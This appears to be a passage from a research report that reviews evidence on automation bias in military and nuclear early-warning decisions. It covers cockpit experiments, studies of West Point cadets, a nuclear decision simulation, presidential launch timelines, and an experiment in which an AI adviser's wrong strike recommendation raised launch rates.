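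The crews' expectations contributed to the errors on both systems. Before the Vincennes shooting, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and American commanders had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The crew had never been in combat before that morning. The Patriot crews were watching for missiles, and their training and software favoured finding them. The evidence that stress contributed is much stronger for the Vincennes. The British inquiry did not list stress among the causes of the Tornado's loss, although a one-minute deadline and an apparent missile overhead must have put the crew under pressure.

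The Navy repeated the error in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew mistook the first jet for a cruise missile of the kind Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at Navy ships. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that an officer noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile's track, and then a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group had entered the Red Sea only a week earlier, and the Houthi attack came sooner than the crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

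### How far this applies to nuclear warning

Nuclear warning officers also look for very rare attacks among many harmless events, and have only minutes to judge each one. Their displays may show a conclusion without the reasons for it, as the Patriot's symbol did. A president would be in much the same position as Rogers, who acted on spoken reports from people he trusted and never saw the figure that contradicted them.

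The main difference is that a Patriot crew could fire in self-defence on its own authority, whereas an American warning officer can only pass an assessment up the chain. But consulting a superior did not prevent the error on Vincennes. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who had no live data link to check whether the aircraft was an F-14, agreed to the engagement and told Rogers to warn the aircraft first.

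The case for waiting is also stronger in a nuclear crisis. Rogers believed he might lose his ship if he hesitated, whereas American submarines could still retaliate if the president waited, and a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions. But in a conventional war between nuclear powers, warning crews would already be tracking real missiles and expecting more, much like the crews in the Gulf and Iraq.

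## Experiments on automated advice, from cockpit simulators to West Point

Experimenters measure how often people rely on a faulty aid by choosing when it will be wrong, leaving people another way to find the right answer, and counting how many follow the aid anyway. They can also give the same task to people without an aid. But most of their participants are students or members of the public, and mistakes in the experiments don't hurt anyone.

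### A cockpit aid that was wrong 12 times in 100

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did the founding work on automation bias in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, which needed almost constant attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed an instruction.

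The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers warned the students that it could fail in both ways. They also said that the map and gauges were always accurate, so the students could have caught every error by glancing at those instruments.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
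| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. This is good evidence that the aid caused the omission errors. The commission errors have no comparison group, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. But a 65% commission error rate is high for instructions that students could have disproved at a glance, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

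Relying on the aid made some sense, though, because a student who always obeyed it without checking anything would have got 88 events right, more than the average student got without it. The students' reliance still counts as automation bias, because checking the accurate instruments on the same screen would have revealed the aid's mistakes. The overall score also counts every mistake equally, but in missile warning, handling thousands of routine signals slightly better would not make up for accepting one false report of a massive attack.

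The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but on average they put each figure at about 82%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds. The students answered these questions after the flights, so they may partly have been explaining their own behaviour.

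### Training, reminders and a second person

Skitka's team then tried to reduce the errors. In a second experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, again with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid against the instruments and another that they must. They told a third group to check and explained how people come to rely too much on such aids and the errors this causes. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

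Only the explanation made a measurable difference. Crews who heard it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.3 for those only told to check and 3.8 for those told that they could check. Even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and the explanation did not reduce omission errors. This may be because a missing announcement, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a person nothing specific to check.

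The second crew member made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Earlier research had found that people often put in less effort when they share a task, and the co-pilots also had a page of multiplication problems to do. But with only 48 crews of each size, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A related NASA study found the same errors among professional pilots flying in pairs, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

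A second warning officer watching the same screen may therefore add little. Skitka's co-pilots had no separate source of data like the one that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

A display can help an officer by organising the evidence or by recommending a decision. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared the two in a "sensor to shooter" simulation, in which 18 participants decided how to attack enemy targets. One aid organised the relevant information, and three others also gave varying degrees of advice on the decision.

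All the aids sped up decisions when they were right. When a generally reliable aid was wrong, people's accuracy fell further if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. When a less reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell with both kinds of aid. The researchers concluded that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should give people organised information, or tools for inspecting the raw data. Eighteen people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but there is a plausible explanation for it. Someone who receives only information still has to work out the answer, and may notice that something does not fit.

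*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and explained both omission and commission errors in terms of attention. When an operator has several tasks, checking the aid takes time away from the others. If the aid is reliable, most checks find nothing wrong, so the operator gradually shifts attention to the other tasks and is looking elsewhere when the aid fails. Some people look at the right instrument but fail to take in what it shows.

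This account fits Skitka's students, who followed an aid they did not especially trust while busy with a joystick task. It also explains why Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and why practice alone did not remove it. If the job is busy enough, an expert has no more attention to spare than a beginner. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's second experiment suggests that training can still reduce it, since crews who heard the explanation followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than crews given the ordinary briefing.

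On this account, better aids should make people less likely to catch the remaining errors. In their 2026 study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when an aid's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. A more reliable aid can still reduce the total number of mistakes, because it makes fewer itself.

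### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question with a military task and a much larger sample. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden.

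After each answer, most participants received a second opinion and could change their minds. The survey randomly attributed this advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was also randomly right or wrong. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how this depended on a person's background in AI, which they measured with an index of factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. They predicted a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer rose, as predicted, from 20% for people with the least background to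 25% for those in the middle, then fell to 16% for people with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the low rate at the start of the curve as algorithm aversion, the peak as automation bias and the low rate at the end as well-calibrated trust. But the curve shows only how often people changed their answers, including from wrong to right, so it cannot by itself show why 20% at the start is too little reliance and 16% at the end is about right. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. Nearly 70% of the changes made by those with more background in AI were for the better, compared with about 50% for those with less. The end of the curve is also uncertain because it is based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

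Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing has good reason to trust an adviser described as extensively tested, so following wrong advice was not always automation bias.

### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier pictures, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to work out the answer.

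Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including roughly half in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. A second analysis is the better measure of how often people follow wrong advice, because it counts only the trials where the advice was wrong. It gave 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it.

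Even the second pair includes people whose first answer was already wrong. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice matched theirs and could mislead only people who had started with the right answer. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and civilians 52%. If they did about as well in the easier trials, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a correct answer about 11% of the time and civilians about 35% of the time.

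| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of: | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which it contradicted a correct first answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the real trials had time limits and partly hidden aircraft, unlike the practice rounds. It suggests that the gap between cadets and civilians may be wider than the published figures show. It also raises the possibility that cadets resisted bad advice because they were better at identifying aircraft, not because they had a sounder attitude to AI, since many of the civilians who gave up their first answer had probably been guessing.

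The adjusted analysis found no clear link between practice scores and errors, but this does not settle the question because skill could have two opposite effects. People who are good at the task more often start with a correct answer that bad advice could change, but they are also more likely to stick to it. These effects could cancel out in an analysis that includes every trial with wrong advice.

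The cadets did respond sensibly to information about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey said it had been extensively tested as when the survey said it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI in general, with more of them disagreeing than agreeing that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians clearly tended to agree. Both findings support the claim that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

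### Did nearly half of the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They put the rate of algorithm aversion at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. If their conclusion were right, the main danger in a military decision aid would be that its users ignored it.

The counts do not support this conclusion. Each cadet judged five of the easier pictures, for a total of 1,180 trials. Four of the nine versions of the advice were correct or incorrect suggestions from an AI, so about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The reported total is 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560, compared with a reported 1,592. The totals must therefore cover nearly every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

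The AI's advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or roughly 258, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those as cases of aversion. For all 229 to be real rejections of the advice, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in almost 90% of those trials, yet they had got 77% of the practice pictures right. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet had almost certainly answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed, and kept the answer.

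The figure of 44–45% is therefore mostly a result of about half of the advice being right and people rarely changing their answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A more basic problem is that a person who agrees with an aid has not rejected it. Some participants no doubt did reject good advice, but the published counts cannot show how many, or whether cadets did so as often as civilians.

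### What the cadets' training may have contributed

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and the cadets earned a small amount of course credit for taking part. Of the cadets, 72% were male, compared with 43% of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries, including some where the survey was in a different language and people may have had different attitudes to AI.

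The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In those three years, chatbots became part of ordinary student life, and many people saw an AI give a confident wrong answer for the first time. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but experience with AI could well affect whether someone accepts an AI's correction. Testing a civilian group in 2025 would have separated the effect of military training from the effect of the three-year gap.

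The finding also rests on only 20 errors by cadets, and mistakes had no consequences. The test could not detect omission errors, because participants always gave their own answer first and then either received advice or moved on. An officer on watch, by contrast, could have an aid that gives no alert and no other prompt to look.

### Israeli personnel and an AI targeting system

The largest recent study of military personnel found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system that the military uses to select targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when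 it came from the AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This is valuable evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in people, while automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An officer could trust an AI less than a colleague and still trust it too much. The lower approval rate is also not clearly algorithm aversion, since the AI's recommendations may have deserved more doubt. More detailed information made people as willing to act on the AI's recommendations as on those of human analysts, which is an improvement only if the AI's recommendations were sound.

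Reports from the war in Gaza seem to conflict with the experiment. According to these reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that suggests people to target, approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The researchers mention such reports in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study. The reader wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. Kahn and colleagues think that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. The field evidence is too disputed to show whether the experiment matches wartime behaviour.

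Rejecting a recommendation also has different consequences in missile warning. Someone who rejects a suggested strike can usually wait for more information, whereas a president who rejects a genuine warning might lose the land-based missiles. High stakes made the Israeli participants more cautious about the machine, but they could make a frightened official either more or less willing to trust it.

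### How large the effect is and what might reduce it

Rates of automation bias differed widely between the experiments, so they give no single figure that could apply to a warning centre. Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong instructions. In the aircraft test, civilians followed the advice in about 18% of the trials where it was wrong, and cadets in about 8%. The students had a demanding second task, and the aid usually gave its instruction before they had looked at the instruments. People in the aircraft test had no other task and had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived.

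That difference suggests having warning officers record a judgement from the sensor data before they see the computer's assessment. No experiment described here tested this directly, and the two studies differed in too many other ways to prove that it would work. It would also use up some of the few minutes available. But it follows from the attention account, since it makes people look at the evidence before the aid's advice can lead them to skip it.

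Research on displays has reached similar conclusions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about an aid's output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. A warning display that gave a paragraph of reasons for its verdict could therefore make a false alarm more convincing. Separate sensor readings would be more useful, because the officer could check the verdict against them.

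Laboratory aids also fail far more often than a warning system would. Skitka's was wrong about once every five and a half minutes, so her students had many chances to learn to check it. A missile warning officer might go through a whole posting without seeing a serious false alarm. According to the attention account, such an officer would check less carefully. But monitoring is a warning officer's main job, and warning officers are not flying an aircraft at the same time, so they should have more attention for it. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

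These experiments provide even less evidence about time pressure. People in the aircraft test were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter deadlines and more heavily hidden aircraft. The time limit also applied to the first identification, before any advice appeared. None of the experiments varied only the time people had to question a machine's advice, so they cannot show how many errors an extra minute would prevent.

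## The minutes available for a launch decision, and a simulation of using them

Published estimates of how long a president would have to make a launch decision during a surprise Russian attack range from two or three minutes to just under ten. This depends mostly on flight times and procedures, so it is easier to estimate than how much an extra minute would help someone questioning a machine, which the experiments on automated advice could not show.

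### From launch to decision

A Russian land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. For the president to launch the American silo-based missiles before the warheads land, officers must first detect and assess the attack, then reach and brief the president. After the decision, the order must reach the crews early enough for the missiles to leave their silos, so the president has only what remains of the 30 minutes to decide.

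Blair estimated each step in his 2019 timeline, which starts with the Russian launch and puts the first detonations 27 to 30 minutes later.

| Step | Minutes after Russian launch | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missiles | 0–1 | 1 |
| Warning teams assess the data and give a first rating | 1–4 | 3 |
| Officers notify the president and call advisers | 4–9 | 5 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 1 |
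| **The president decides** | **10–17** | **7** |
| The Pentagon confirms the president's identity | 17–18 | 1 |
| The command centre writes and sends the order | 18–20 | 2 |
| Crews check the order and send the launch signal | 20–22 | 2 |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 5 |

The steps before the decision take ten minutes and the steps after it take another ten. Subtracting both from 27 leaves seven.

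The president could not spend all seven minutes thinking, because briefers would be giving updates and advisers might be speaking. The ground radars also detect the missiles only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. If they confirmed the attack at the fifteenth minute, a president who had waited for them would have two minutes left. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, similarly gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* puts the limit at fewer than ten minutes, after a briefing that might last less than one minute.

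These times are experts' reconstructions, not measurements from drills. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis say the whole launch process for land-based missiles takes two minutes, while Blair allows two minutes for the crews' part alone. An error of two or three minutes in any step would be a large share of the time the president has to decide.

### Shorter flights and slower warning

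A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, according to Blair's 2018 article. The table below shows the same subtraction for that case and several others.

| Case | First warheads land | Time before decision | Time after decision | Left for the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's timeline | 27 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Warheads land at the end of his range | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
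| Warning or conference takes 4 minutes longer | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Nearby submarine, all silo missiles must escape | 15 | 10 | 10 | None (5 short) |
| Nearby submarine, only the first must escape | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If submarine missiles were aimed at the silos, the last American missiles would not launch until five minutes after the warheads landed, even if the decision were instant. An attacker might instead aim the submarine missiles at Washington. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time, particularly one with cruise missiles or manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which existing radars and satellites are poorly suited to tracking. They also expect that a conventional war would already have damaged some of these sensors by the time Russia was most likely to attempt a disarming strike.

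Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection would gain only "seconds or minutes" in a large attack, and on Blair's timeline it could save one minute at most. Getting people onto the call takes longer than any other step before the decision. A brain–computer interface might save a few seconds in reading a display, but it would not help officers reach a defence secretary who was asleep or on a plane. Chambers and colleagues recommend more reliable conference links and more practice for senior advisers, most of whom have had little exposure to the procedure.

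### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) built a virtual reality simulation of this decision, called the Nuclear Biscuit after the card a president uses to confirm their identity. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, says the two collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021.

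In the simulation, a participant plays the president. An alarm sounds, and an officer leads the president to a secure facility where a clock is counting down from 15 minutes (D'Agostino, 2022, *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*). Sensors have detected 299 missiles heading from Russia to the United States, according to *'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021), a Guardian reporter's account of taking part. The president has three retaliatory options, which would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. Advisers told Borger to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he was killed. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes needed to order a launch, and participants never learn what happens next.

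Most participants chose to retaliate. In December 2021, Kütt told Borger that most had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". Riles's later interview with Weiner gives the share who launched as two-thirds, which sounds lower, but the two accounts may cover different groups of participants. Participants said they had felt uncertain but under pressure to decide. In a seminar abstract for the Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt say the results, from one experiment and two controlled observations, cast doubt on the assumption that a president would decide rationally.

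The evidence for participants' reasons comes from interviews after the simulation. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) describes data files that contain transcripts of those interviews and of what participants did. It lists no heart rates or other physiological measurements, so the files contain no direct measure of participants' stress.

The project's descriptions also don't mention a group that had more time. Without one, nobody can tell how many participants would have chosen not to launch if they had been given an hour. The options offered may have affected their decisions as much as the time limit did. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, a web page on the psychology of nuclear decisions, reports that many people choose not to launch when "no launch" is an explicit option, and that most retaliate when it is not.

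Surveys without a countdown also show that the options offered affect people's answers. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. In one group, 31.6% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the war, and in a separate group, 27.6% preferred a strike that would kill 2 million.

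When the participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%. Slovic and Lin argue that the larger strike made the smaller one look acceptable. The president in the Nuclear Biscuit also compares several death tolls, and the same effect could make the option with the lowest, 5 million, seem moderate.

An earlier survey, which set no deadline, found even more support for nuclear use. Scientific American reports that in a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 56% of participants approved a nuclear strike on Iran that would kill 100,000 civilians. A high rate of launching in a simulation therefore need not come from time pressure, although answering a survey is very different from ordering a launch, and the Iran scenarios involve using nuclear weapons first, not retaliating.

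The launch rate does not measure automation bias either. To measure it, the researchers would have to give some participants a false warning along with evidence that it was false, and count how many ignored that evidence.

The simulation also had a political purpose. Weiner and Kütt designed it with Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons and helped pay for the project, and they showed it to officials in Munich and to members of Congress. Richard Burt, a former American arms control negotiator, said people "come out a changed person". The simulation may well persuade people that the decision is frightening, but that is weak evidence of how often a real president would launch by mistake.

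### What an extra minute is worth

Chambers and colleagues relied on documents, 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises. They did not test experimentally how decision time affects a president's choices, and they acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. They explain that haste could lead a president to launch because of a false warning, or leave the president too unsure to order a strike that would have prevented further attacks.

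To isolate the effect of time, an experiment would randomly assign people seven, 15 or 60 minutes to respond to the same scenario with the same options. Some warnings would be false, and the researchers would count mistakes on both false and real warnings. Everyone would also have to receive the same information. Otherwise, people with more time might do better only because they saw more evidence.

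A real president would face that same mixture of time and evidence. In the invented crisis described earlier, a second, independent sensor raised the chance of a real attack from 50% to 99% if it confirmed the alarm, or lowered it to 1% if it did not. Waiting for radar data could therefore help far more than spending the same amount of time rechecking the satellite data. Extra time without new evidence might still let an adviser raise a doubt or the president calm down, but the simulation cannot show how much this would help.

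### Would faster computers give leaders more time?

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that automation, used properly, could "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis". If computers process warnings and transmit orders faster, the president has more of an incoming missile's flight time left to make a decision. They use "automation" mainly to mean software that follows rules written by people. In 2019, they considered machine learning too immature to work without human control in nuclear operations.

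On Blair's timeline, instant detection and assessment would save four minutes, and an instant launch message would save two more. The president would then have at most 13 minutes instead of seven, which would be a large improvement.

But the warning teams use three of those minutes to make their first judgment of whether the attack is real. Eliminating their assessment would take time from the officers best able to spot a false alarm, because they can examine the sensor data, and give it to a president who would have to rely on a summary. The argument is stronger for software that helps the teams check a warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software to discard false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier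 ones, or flag a sensor that was behaving oddly. If these tools worked, officers could resolve a false alarm before anyone called the president.

Critics reply that people would use the time saved to act faster. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* itself warns that the need to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. She links the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, to the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports a similar complaint about speed from critics at a Washington hearing. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference abstract about nuclear decisions, suggests that AI decision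 aids may push leaders towards aggression by accelerating decisions to use force.

The targeting evidence does not apply directly to a president under missile attack. A commander choosing targets can often gain an advantage by striking sooner, but a president on Blair's timeline gains nothing by deciding in the twelfth minute instead of the seventeenth. The president could therefore use any time saved earlier to think.

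Faster processing could, however, create a launch option that does not exist now. On the figures above, the United States could not launch all its silo missiles before warheads from a nearby submarine hit them, because the process is five minutes too slow. If automation saved six minutes, launch under attack would become possible, but five of those minutes would go to making up the shortfall, and the president would have only one minute to decide.

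Critics also warn that rivals would match any increase in speed. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries to be more willing to accept risky automation if they fear losing the ability to retaliate. But faster Russian computers would not shorten Russian missiles' flight time, so they would not by themselves cancel the minutes an American president had gained. The danger is greater before any launch, because if AI helped one side find the other's mobile missiles and submarines, the threatened side might prepare to launch earlier in a crisis. This is a forecast, and neither the targeting reports nor the conference abstract provides evidence that rivals have responded this way.

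The third objection is that leaders could receive more information than they can use. Slovic and Lin argue that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can absorb them, and that even accurate information can mislead. For example, they imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, but a worried official interprets the movement as a possible sign of preparations.

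Their Iran survey supports part of this argument, since participants responded almost identically to very different death tolls even when given explicit casualty figures. But the survey did not vary how much information people received or how quickly it arrived, so it is not evidence of overload. Whether AI would overload a president also depends on what the display leaves out. Chambers and colleagues want a visual aid that is detailed enough to be accurate and simple enough to use. This is hard to achieve because a detail left out for simplicity might be the one that would have exposed a false alarm.

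### Which deadlines come from policy

The incoming missiles' flight time determines when the warheads will land, but the president's deadline for deciding comes from the plan to launch the silo missiles before then. On Blair's timeline, that deadline falls in the seventeenth minute.

The submarines do not need that deadline. Even if the president gives the order in the seventeenth minute, Blair expects them not to begin launching until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have started to explode on American soil. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that the hurry is left over from the Cold War and that deterrence no longer requires it, because most American nuclear weapons are now on submarines at sea.

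The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that a president who waited for the attack to land would have more time to understand events and would be less likely to retaliate over a false alarm. It adds that any nuclear explosion on American territory would be catastrophic. But launching the silo missiles would not stop warheads already in flight. By waiting, the United States would lose missiles and, if Chambers and colleagues are right, some deterrence. They propose reducing the pressure to launch early by making more of the nuclear forces able to survive an attack.

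Policy cannot remove every physical deadline. A submarine's missiles might kill a president in Washington within 15 minutes, and an attack could cut communications with the nuclear forces. A president who feared either might order a launch early even if US submarines were safe. Faster warning would give the president a better chance of escaping, but a successor who can take over and communications that survive the attack would do more to remove the reason to hurry.

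Many nuclear decisions would not have to be made within minutes. Chambers and colleagues think the United States is most likely to consider using nuclear weapons promptly after an enemy has used them in a regional war. The pressure would then come from events on the battlefield, nervous allies and the risk of another strike, and the president might have hours or days to decide. An aid that saved three minutes would make little difference, and officers would have time to check its output against other sources before anyone acted on it.

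## A crisis experiment in which an AI adviser wrongly recommends a nuclear strike

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao Burga (2024) describes an experiment that put 113 people in a situation like Petrov's. An AI wrongly reported that a nuclear attack was likely and recommended striking first, while the other evidence suggested no attack. The Nuclear Biscuit simulation did not combine a false warning with contrary evidence in this way. The experiment was Burga's honours thesis at Brown University, according to a profile by IAPS, an AI policy institute he later joined. It was small and few participants were experts, but it tested automation bias in a nuclear decision far more directly than the cockpit and aircraft experiments.

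### Five crises with North Korea

Every participant read five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. Each came with 25 early warning indicators, which ranged from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean North Korea was preparing an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Spending about four seconds on each indicator would have left no time to read an AI's advice.

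Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment. Burga led them to believe that it came from a language model specialising in military and nuclear matters, but he had manipulated the output. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how accurate they and the AI had been. The AI was roughly right all four times for one group, but for the other it failed once, rating a low-risk crisis as highly dangerous.

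In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked calm, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike. It supposedly relied on the same 25 indicators and had no secret information.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Launch rate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI that had been right four times | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages in Burga's summary. They are the only whole numbers that produce all three percentages and add up to 113. They also reproduce his test result for the difference between the first and last groups (p = 0.967).

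### How certain the effect is

People with the trusted AI launched 22.6 percentage points more often than people without AI. The standard error of the difference is √(0.314 × 0.686 / 35 + 0.088 × 0.912 / 34), or about 9.2 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 5 to 41 points. Burga describes the increase as more than threefold, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a nearly twelvefold one.

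The result also depends on very few people. If the AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. If one fewer person in the trusted-AI group had launched, that figure would have been 6%, above the usual 5% cut-off.

The participants' estimates of the danger are a second piece of evidence, and a few unusual people are less likely to explain them. People whose AI had always been right gave significantly higher estimates in the final crisis than people without AI. Across the experiment, people tended to launch once they put the chance of attack at about 61%, so anyone who fully accepted the AI's estimate of 67% had a reason to strike. But 24 of the 35 did not launch. The AI probably made some people more willing to strike, but the experiment can't show how many.

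### Would a human adviser have had the same effect?

No group in the experiment received the same wrong advice from a human analyst. Burga acknowledges that people might have followed a credible human just as readily, in which case the result would reflect trust in advisers generally. This is plausible, because in the West Point aircraft test Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI.

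The answer affects the choice of remedy. If people defer equally to an AI and a human analyst, replacing the AI with an analyst would reduce the danger only if the analyst made fewer mistakes or made them at different times. Whatever the answer, the wrong recommendation would still have caused the extra launches.

Launching a nuclear attack on the AI's recommendation was a clear case of over-reliance, although another objection is that trusting the AI was reasonable. About 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 7% reported any in nuclear security. A layperson with less than two minutes might well assume that a specialised model could detect a pattern in the indicators that they could not. But four correct assessments are little evidence of reliability. For someone who starts with no idea how accurate the AI is, a standard rule of thumb (Laplace's rule of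 succession) gives a (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83%, chance that the next assessment will be right. That leaves a one in six chance of error, even before considering the calm indicators.

### Why the real effect could be larger or smaller

The stakes were imaginary, and three of the 34 people without AI launched a nuclear strike even though the indicators looked calm. Real officials would surely do so much less often. Burga suggests that they might also be less likely to follow the AI's bad advice. If people defer to a machine to save effort, officials facing a real war would be more willing to make that effort. They may also be more sceptical of AI than his participants, or more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public.

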